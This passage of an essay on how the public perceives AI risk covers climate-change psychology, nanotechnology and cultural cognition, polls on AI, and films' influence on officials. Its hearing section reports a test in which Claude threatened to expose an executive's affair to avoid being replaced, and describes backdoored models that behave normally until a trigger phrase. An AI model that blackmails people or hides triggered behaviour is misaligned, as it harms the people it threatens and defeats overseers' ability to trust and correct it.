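Weber considered how climate change rates on dread and unknown risk, two dimensions psychologists use to describe how people perceive risks. People who think of it as a slow rise in temperature will probably find it familiar and, in principle, controllable, since they could move from Miami to Vancouver. In her view, it arouses dread only when they imagine rapid, catastrophic change or hardship for future generations. A danger's name can also affect how much people fear it. Weber cites a study by Sinaceur and Heath in which reports about "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used the scientific names.

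Researchers can study how people picture a danger by giving them a term, asking what comes to mind first, and asking how good or bad it feels. Smith and Leiserowitz analysed the images that Americans associated with global warming in four national surveys between 2002 and 2010. They found a large increase in "naysayer" associations, which expressed extreme scepticism about the issue. These associations and people's overall feelings about global warming predicted their perception of its risk better than political party, ideology or cultural values did.

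This is less surprising for the naysayers than it looks, because someone whose first thought is disbelief has almost answered the question about risk already. The trend over time is more informative. Anthony Leiserowitz and his co-author found that many Americans' images moved away from the scientists' view during years when climate scientists were trying hard to alarm the public. People's picture of a danger can change in either direction when they have no experience to check it against.

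### Far away and close to home

Climate change may also seem vague because its worst effects lie in the future. Trope and Liberman's construal level theory holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. In Weber's examples, people think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years as an abstraction, but they picture particular streets and windows when a hurricane is due tomorrow. Concrete images evoke feelings that abstract ones mostly don't. A policy to limit warming therefore requires people to give up something they can picture now for a benefit that is still abstract to them.

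Economists describe a similar pattern in how people value costs and benefits over time. Under constant discounting, each extra year of delay reduces the value of an amount A by the same proportion. Many people instead behave roughly as if its value after t years were

A / (1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, a delay from today to next year halves the value, but a delay from year five to year six reduces it by only 14%. Weber considers this mostly a restatement of impatience, and thinks that the difference between abstract and concrete images may help to explain it.

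If distance keeps people calm, making the danger feel closer should move them to act. Weber recommended trying this, for instance by simulating what warming would do to a person's home region. Her evidence was indirect, and a later experiment by Dutt and Gonzalez supports the idea only partly. It compared description with experience in choices about climate risks. People who read a description took the risky option more often when the consequences came late rather than early, and when the cost was small rather than large. Neither timing nor cost made a difference among people who learned from experienced outcomes.

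An early date did make readers more cautious, as the theory predicts, but impatience alone would have the same effect, whether or not they pictured anything. The result for experience weakens the hope that simulations will improve judgement, because people who ignore the size of a loss are judging it badly. People also give up much less when making a choice in a laboratory than when paying a higher fuel bill. Weber herself warned that worry may be necessary for action but not enough.

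### Whether worry runs out

Raising the alarm about one danger might reduce concern about others, because people may have a limited capacity for worry. Weber calls this the finite pool of worry. Her main evidence is a study by Hansen, Marx and Weber of farmers in Argentina. The farmers made decisions about crops and rated their worry about politics, the weather and two kinds of prices from 0 to 10. They then made the same decisions with a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

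These results don't show that the pool is finite. The farmers rated all four worries side by side, so some may have used the scale to rank them. Those farmers would then rate politics lower after a bad forecast even if they worried about it as much as before. People can also stop paying attention to a danger without thinking it any less serious. That would explain Weber's other example, in which Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 2001. Researchers have since tested the idea more directly with headlines about AI.

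Weber also describes a single action bias, in which people take one step against a danger and then stop, apparently because that step has relieved their worry. Farmers who worried about global warming in the early 1990s changed how they farmed, changed how they sold their crops, or lobbied the government, but they rarely did more than one of these. In the Argentine research, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance. This may be because storage relieved their worry, or because farmers who had paid for storage had less money for irrigation and less need of insurance.

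### Using AI every day

People who use AI regularly are gaining experience of it, and most of that experience is harmless. In June and July 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 16% of American adults said that they had used AI almost every day in the past month, and 21% said that they had not used it at all in that time. If one chatbot conversation in 1,000 did serious harm (an invented figure), someone who had one conversation a day for a year would still have a 69% chance of never having a seriously harmful one.

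This experience is even less useful for judging the risk of loss of control or extinction. The students in Haifa drew from the same option they later played, so they learned something about it from every draw. But a pleasant conversation with today's chatbot reveals little about a more capable system that nobody has built yet, or about someone else's attempt to make a weapon.

Harmless use may still reassure people who have heard the warnings. In one experiment, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the sure loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they tended to gamble. If people respond to AI the same way, those who use it should worry less than those who don't, until something goes badly wrong.

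A survey by Chapman University in California found a difference of this kind, according to Gazzetta's Greek report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,221 American adults online between 7 and 21 April 2026. Of those who used AI at least once a week, 46% were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it.

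Chance could account for much of the nine-point gap between weekly users and never-users. The survey's margin of error was 3.79 points for the whole sample. If each group had made up half the sample, the margin on the difference between them would have been about 7.6 points. The true margin is wider because occasional users belonged to neither group.

Even a real gap in worry between users and non-users would not prove that using AI calms people, because those who worry less may be more willing to use it. David Brancaccio, who discussed the survey in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), could not tell from the data whether familiarity increases trust or technology enthusiasts use AI more. In the Annenberg center's poll of February and March 2026, 95% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 46% of non-users. Heavy users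 have therefore heard more about AI as well as used it more, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of description and experience.

Changes over time count against the simplest version of the theory. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. If use alone decided how people felt, opinion should have improved. Use may still have a calming effect that bad news about AI outweighed, or the new users may have taken it up reluctantly, for work or study.

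Comparisons by age are no clearer. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that younger people were somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which CBS suggested might be because they are more familiar with it. Two months earlier, Quinnipiac had found that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. The pollsters asked different questions, and young people looking for a first job have reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to how often they use it.

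Overall concern about AI also differs from what Weber saw with climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 49.2% feared AI replacing people at work, while 41.5% feared climate change affecting where they lived. Most of the AI harms in these questions were still ahead, so Americans had evidently become worried without experiencing them.

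News coverage may be part of the reason. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who leads the Chapman survey, says in a statement from Chapman University (2025) that rare events can feel like daily threats when the media show them vividly and often. Someone who reads about a dozen AI failures in a month has learned of each by description, but the repetition may affect them much as experience would. These reports make failures look too common because newspapers don't cover the conversations in which nothing went wrong, while users' own experience can make failures look too rare because it consists almost entirely of such conversations.

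## Nanotechnology: how values shape judgement of an unfamiliar technology

In 2006, most Americans had read little or nothing about nanotechnology, and few had knowingly used it. Nanotechnology means making and using materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, where familiar substances can behave differently. The few people who knew about it mostly liked it, so some researchers expected others to like it too as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, calls this expectation the familiarity hypothesis. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, led the research team, which included Paul Slovic from the nuclear power studies. The team suspected that information would instead divide people according to their values.

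### Opinions without knowledge

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment in full. The researchers surveyed 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. In this group, 53% had heard nothing about nanotechnology before and 28% just a little, but 89% gave an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits.

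Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, take this as a sign of a fast emotional reaction. It may also show that people tend to answer questions they are asked. The survey told people to skip any question they were unsure about, but someone can choose "slightly outweigh" without feeling much either way.

Among people who had heard at least some information about nanotechnology, 81% expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the better-informed group also worried less about nuclear power, guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have reduced worry about gay marriage, so Kahan and colleagues concluded that something else made these people both less worried and more curious. Education, individualism, being male and being white all predicted having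 heard of nanotechnology. Comparisons between AI users and non-users have the same weakness, since the two groups may differ in more than their experience of AI.

### One text, two reactions

The other 350 or so participants read the same short statement and then two more paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, including food containers that kill bacteria, better sunscreen, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other said that research on the risks was inconclusive, that some of the materials might harm the environment or people who breathed them in, and that invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy and national security. The researchers compared two separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading may change their answer to seem open-minded.

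All participants also responded to statements about how society should work. Twelve statements measured how far a person accepts differences in rank and power between groups (hierarchy versus equality), and 18 measured how far a person thinks people should look after themselves without help or interference from society (individualism versus community). The researchers divided the participants near the middle of each scale.

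The table gives each group's average answer on nanotechnology, where 1 means the risks will greatly outweigh the benefits and 4 means the opposite.

| Group | Short statement only | Also read the two paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
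| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The two paragraphs barely changed the overall average, because readers with different values moved in opposite directions. Individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than communitarians among people who had not read the paragraphs, but 0.19 points more favourable among those who had. The difference between the groups therefore shifted by 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4, so values had an effect, but not a large one. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a press release from the study's funder, Pew Charitable Trusts, reported that people with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to see the risks as outweighing the benefits. But the average for both groups stayed slightly on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, 2.5.

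The evidence is also weaker for the split between hierarchs and egalitarians than for the split between individualists and communitarians. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and so are easier to pass. The split between individualists and communitarians met the usual 5% standard, but the split between hierarchs and egalitarians met only a 10% standard. Under an ordinary two-tailed test, chance alone would produce a split as large as the one between hierarchs and egalitarians 10% to 20% of the time. Republicans and Democrats also moved apart, but by too little to rule out chance.

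### What could explain the split

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. They argue that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous. Individualists admire commerce and tend to doubt that a product is dangerous, because the government may restrict it if it is. People who favour hierarchy hear a warning about industry as an attack on those in charge. Egalitarians blame industry for inequality, and communitarians associate it with selfishness, so both readily believe that it causes harm. The researchers think people do this without noticing.

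A simpler explanation is that the researchers asked whether the risks would outweigh the benefits, which depends on what people care about as well as what they believe. Someone who has no use for faster computers but cares a lot about privacy could read the text accurately and still decide that the risks were greater. To show that values had changed people's factual beliefs, the researchers would have had to ask about those beliefs separately, for example by asking how likely the materials were to damage the lungs.

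The measures of values can also be criticised. The researchers decided at random who read the text but could not assign people their values, so the real cause might be something that goes with those values. Liberals and conservatives also moved apart after reading, as did white and Black participants. Statements about how far society should interfere with individuals are close to opinions on regulation, so using them to explain people's views of an industry that might need regulating is a little circular. The answers within each scale were consistent with one another, which shows that the statements belong together but not that they measure the cause.

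Results from other studies have been mixed. In Sweden, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that earlier questionnaires based on the same cultural theory explained only a small part of the differences in people's risk judgements. Another well-known experiment by Kahan's group had found that people who were good with numbers were more biased by their politics, but when Emil Persson and colleagues repeated it in 2021, they did not clearly confirm this. Neither study tested the nanotechnology result itself, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on one experiment with 350 readers.

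Kahan and Rejeski describe a later experiment that gives the mechanism better support. The team varied which use of nanotechnology the text emphasised. When it emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When it emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The team also tried to bring the two sides together by describing companies that made money from cleaning up the environment, but this did not work. Telling people that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in water or from biological weapons made the technology itself seem more dangerous, apparently because anxiety about these threats spread to it. Companies that promote AI as a defence against new weapons could run into the same problem.

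John Gastil, another member of the team, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that opinion might divide as it had over nuclear power and climate change. Nanotechnology never became a political cause on that scale, so the experiment showed only that people could divide over it.

### Whom to believe

Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed that people who know little about a hazard judge it by how much they trust the authorities who manage it, while people who know the hazard well do not need to. They asked 91 students to rate the risks and benefits of a range of hazards and their trust in the authorities responsible. Students with more trust saw less risk and more benefit in hazards they knew little about, but trust made no clear difference for hazards they knew well.

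This small study of students found a correlation, which could arise because people who already fear a technology distrust whoever runs it. But that would not easily explain why the link was missing for familiar hazards. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledges that researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and argues that the kind of trust matters too. A person may trust officials because of their record, or because they seem to share the person's values. Nobody has a record of controlling AI systems far more capable than today's, so people who judge that danger by trust must depend more on shared values.

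Kahan's team tested this kind of trust by attributing arguments about nanotechnology to invented experts. According to Kahan and Rejeski, people tended to agree with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever side that expert took. When experts who shared their values appeared on both sides, people with different values disagreed less, so trust can reduce division as well as deepen it.

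### Whether the public is making a mistake

If people judge a technology by their values or by whom they trust, governments have to decide how far to act on that judgement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that frightened people often make the mistake of thinking about how bad an outcome would be and neglecting how unlikely it is, like the people who would pay only a little more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than an unlikely one. He thought they also overlook dangers that arouse no feeling, and the harm that precautions can do. Sunstein wanted officials to check public fears with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the harm a rule is expected to prevent with the rule's cost.

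Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, that much of what Sunstein called error was a disagreement about values. People may object to a risk because those exposed never agreed to it, or because others receive the profits, and a count of expected deaths measures neither. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic had described conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust. He denied that public ignorance or irrationality causes these conflicts.

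Suppose two factories each cause one expected death a year. In the first, the people at risk are well-paid workers who know the danger and accept it. In the second, they are neighbours whom nobody consulted. The expected loss is the same, but someone can prefer the first factory without miscalculating the risk. An analyst could allow for this preference by counting each neighbour's death as two, but choosing that number is a moral judgement that no calculation can settle.

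Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is itself a source of error, because it leads people to settle questions of fact by their values. He seems right, since whether a particle damages the lungs does not depend on what anyone thinks of commerce. If people adjust their beliefs about a danger to suit their values, as Kahan and his colleagues claim, those beliefs become weaker evidence about the danger, even if they are good evidence about the values. A government can therefore reasonably listen to the public on how much consent and fairness matter without relying on it to estimate the probability of an accident.

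Human extinction would involve so many deaths that giving extra weight to consent would change little in any calculation. Values are a poor guide to the probability of extinction, but they matter in deciding who may set the acceptable probability, because a company that builds a dangerous AI system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to.

### Party and values in opinion about AI

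*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,524 American adults, carried out in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It used measures of values adapted from Kahan's work. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology were important predictors of attitudes to AI. According to the summary of the research in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more individualistic people were more positive about AI, which matches the nanotechnology result. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that values influence attitudes to AI and not the reverse, so the model could not test this.

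More recent polls compare people by party or vote, which is a cruder measure. In November 2025, the Pew Research Center found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life but divided over whether they trusted the United States to regulate it, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time*.

Politico and the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September 2026 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and grouped them by their 2024 presidential vote. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% on the right and 17% on the left thought it almost certain. If each side had about 700 people in the sample, chance could still hide a true difference of about four points. Another 17% on the right and 26% on the left chose the next answer, a "significant" risk, bringing the totals to 34% and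 43%. On the left, 58% wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% on the right. Even on the right, slightly more people favoured a pause than favoured continuing (40%).

A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published in October found a wider gap over extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the figures by party.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
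|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The gap over extinction was 16 points, compared with nine for the top two answers in the Politico poll. The difference may come from the wording of the questions, or from grouping people by party instead of by vote, so it does not show that opinions diverged in the weeks between the polls.

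In the October poll, the parties disagreed most about inequality, with a gap of 30 points, while majorities in both saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. In September, Common Dreams reported an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats but about four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Kahan's theory would predict the most disagreement on inequality and the environment. But Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about both, so people may simply have applied their existing opinions to AI.

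Worry about jobs also differs by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* shows that in February and March 2026, 37% of Democrats were somewhat or very worried about losing work to AI, compared with 21% of Republicans. Among people who were working, the figures were about 51% and 31%. Values may not be the cause, because *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup data on American workers, finds that Democrats more often work in occupations exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, though the gap was too small to distinguish from chance once the analysis accounted for education. Democrats both used AI more and worried more, which does not fit well with the idea that using AI reduces worry.

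People's beliefs about AI's economic effects may also matter for policy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by what they expected AI to do to prices, products and jobs. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt. These beliefs followed existing political divisions, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit them.

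Party leaders may already be affecting opinion. President Trump, a Republican, called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wants the United States to lead the field. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans considered American leadership in AI highly important, compared with 34% of Democrats. Republicans and Democrats have also come to see some companies differently. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans tend to be more favourable to business, so these differences fit Kahan's theory. They would also appear if people simply followed their party's leaders, and researchers can't distinguish the two explanations using polls taken at one moment.

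The public shows little division on some questions about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concluded in July that AI was not a polarised issue, though it found some differences by party. In an AP-NORC poll from late September, reported by Boston 25 News, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties thought it was important for the government to keep AI under human control.

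Kahan's experiment with invented experts suggests that AI has not divided people more partly because public figures with different values have supported the same position. The progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at a Washington forum in September that called for a stronger response to AI. Many voters also get little guidance from party loyalty. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party would handle it better.

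## Films and written scenarios as sources of images for officials and voters

When nobody has experienced a danger, people can judge it by images from a film or a written scenario. Republicans and Democrats have watched many of the same films, though they may listen to different politicians about AI. Several popular accounts credit a film with changing a president's policy, but some of these accounts have much better evidence than others.

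### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* reports that President Reagan brought up the film at a White House meeting on 8 June and described the plot, since nobody else there had seen it. The journalist Kaplan (2016) writes that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". After 15 months of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

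Other people had been pressing for such a policy. The engineer Willis Ware had worried about computer security for more than a decade, according to /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie*, and BRG's *Nervous System* describes similar warnings inside the National Security Agency (NSA). GAO's *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983) summarises October 1983 testimony in which Congress's audit agency called for a comprehensive policy. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens by citing recent advances in microelectronics as its reason. An apparent draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is catalogued under 1 September 1983, less than three months after the meeting. If that date is right, officials either responded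 to Reagan quickly or had already begun work on the policy.

The film very likely got the president's attention, and it may have led the government to write the policy sooner. It is much less clear whether the government would have written a policy without the film. The policy put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's information systems, but civil libertarians in Congress objected, and a 1987 law limited the agency to military computers.

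Still, this is the best case for the usefulness of fiction, because Vessey could look up the answer to Reagan's question. Reagan also took only part of the film seriously. He asked about people breaking into military computers, but not about a computer trying to launch missiles by itself, as the one in the film does.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

Four months later Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by saying it showed why his policy should continue. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast,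 according to the notes on Reagan's diary for that day.

Some people credit the film with Reagan's later turn towards talks with the Soviet Union. His diary supports the claim that it upset him, but he drew from it a conclusion he already held, much as readers of the nanotechnology text reacted according to their values. He also had other reasons for alarm. According to a briefing outline described in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. The day he wrote about propaganda, Reagan also attended a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He later read intelligence about Soviet fears of war and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us" (National Security Archive, 2013). The film may have added to his alarm, but nobody can separate its effect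 from that of the briefings and intelligence.

### Biden, Vance and rogue AI

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David one weekend. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, a White House aide who watched the film with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

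Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order, but the evidence for this is weak. Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners, including one in San Francisco in June, before the film opened. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. They report that these experiences led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material, and they don't link any part of the order to the film.

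In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed written scenario published the month before by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It tells a story about companies that use AI to speed up AI research. In one of its two endings, the systems deceive their makers and eventually kill nearly everyone. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

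A race with China also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so Vance could have taken this worry from it. But he had already told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. His answer to Douthat shows that he had thought about the possibility of losing control of AI, which is more than the *Mission: Impossible* report shows about Biden, but it doesn't show that *AI 2027* changed what Vance would do.

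### *The Matrix* at a House hearing

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). In his opening statement, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a photograph of a woman whom AI had helped to speak again after a stroke, then an exchange in which a chatbot approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents. He next played news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, followed by a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*. He described the clip as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

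Krishnamoorthi called the scenario a wake-up call for Congress and warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence, or AI that at least matches human abilities. That lesson fits the film poorly, because its machines defeat people of every country. But he also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and he announced a bill that would require such systems to follow human values and laws. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi thought the clip was embarrassing and denied that it came from *The Matrix*, but granted that this kind of thinking can lead people to important truths.

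No other member or witness mentioned the film. Members who asked about loss of control usually referred to experiments or to the witnesses' testimony. Neal Dunn, a Republican, raised a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair. Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said no, because companies do such research and publish it.

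Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said that a developer could hide such behaviour until a trigger phrase activated it, and that one of his teams would need about a month to test a model for it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, asked where the red line should be for AI that conducts its own research. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said it should be drawn at a system that could build its own successors. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in any country could lead to an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She ran out of time and requested written answers.

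Much of the rest of the hearing was about chips, electricity, jobs and beating China. Dusty Johnson said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them, then asked where data centres should be and whether safety work would slow the country down. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness at the hearing that would have been unthinkable months earlier. The clip contributed little to that awareness, since members could have asked all of these questions without it.

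The blackmail test resembles a film in that the researchers made up the company, the emails and the affair. A film's writer also makes up what the AI does, but the researchers did not make up Claude's behaviour. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. The test therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often one would in ordinary use.

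### What people picture when they think of AI

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI for a 2019 article. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity or humanity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil people's desires | People no longer needing one another |
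| Power over others | Machines turning against their makers |

In their account, control separates each hope from its fear. For instance, people hope to gain power from an army of obedient robots and fear that the robots will stop obeying. Only the last row has much to do with a film like *The Matrix*. Machines could cause the other feared outcomes while doing exactly what people ask.

Cave, Dihal and a colleague also presented versions of these eight hopes and fears to a representative sample of the British public. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, aroused more excitement than concern. When asked what AI was, 25% of respondents described robots. This is consistent with the idea that films shape the public's picture of AI, but people may also associate AI with robots because factories use them, and the survey could not show where respondents' images came from.

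More recent work suggests that people also form images of AI by using it. Myra Cheng and colleagues collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, ranging from tools to thieves. Within a year, the metaphors became about a third more human-like on the researchers' measure, and also warmer. Old films can't easily explain such a quick change, but it may reflect the large number of people who had recently begun talking to chatbots.

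### Whether fiction misleads or informs

Critics of robot films say that the films teach people to fear the wrong thing and encourage them to see minds in machines. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) say in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI as human-like. They also suggest that the habit would exist without films. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a chase, with fear and escape. The researchers cite a theory that evolution favoured this tendency because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less harmful than missing a real one. Fluent language strengthens this tendency, since until recently only people could produce it.

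People who assume that an AI must hate humans to be dangerous can misjudge the risk in two ways. They may watch for signs of anger and overlook a system that feels nothing but does serious damage while pursuing a goal its makers set badly. Or, if they find the idea of an angry machine absurd, they may dismiss the danger altogether.

Defenders of fiction reply that people who know no story about a danger may never consider it. *WarGames*, for example, prompted a question from Reagan that started an inquiry. The two views are compatible, because a story can justify asking whether something could happen without giving much reason to believe that it will.

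Experts who disagree about human extinction from AI seem to disagree mainly about how it would come about, and a film scene of humans fighting machines begins after those disputed steps have happened. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed chiefly over forecasts and causes. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts.

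Films also favour harm that a camera can show. An employer who quietly stops hiring beginners makes a dull scene, as does an official who gradually stops checking a computer's recommendations. An AI model with a hidden trigger phrase looks like a safe one until somebody uses the phrase. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias" that could lead people to underestimate dangers that make poor stories. Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, because the characters would have no chance to respond.

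A written scenario such as *AI 2027* can include the slow and hidden steps, so readers can argue with each one. But more detail makes a story more convincing while making that exact story less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but a reader who found every step plausible might well guess a much higher figure. Readers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger because they reject one step, although other sequences could lead to the same end.

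## Experiments with headlines, stories and talks about AI risk

Researchers can test the effect of a message about AI by choosing at random who gets it and comparing those people with others who didn't. If the people who got it end up more worried, the message is the likely cause. The effect of *WarGames* on Reagan in 1983 can't be tested this way, because there is no comparison case in which he didn't see the film.

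Most of these experiments measure concern. Greater concern may make people's judgement less accurate, since a message can frighten them about something that will never happen. It also may not lead to action, because people can worry about a danger for years without signing a petition or changing their vote.

### Whether extinction headlines distract people

Some critics believe the distraction hypothesis, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the spread of false information. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The hypothesis would make sense if people had a finite pool of worry, as Weber suggested for climate change.

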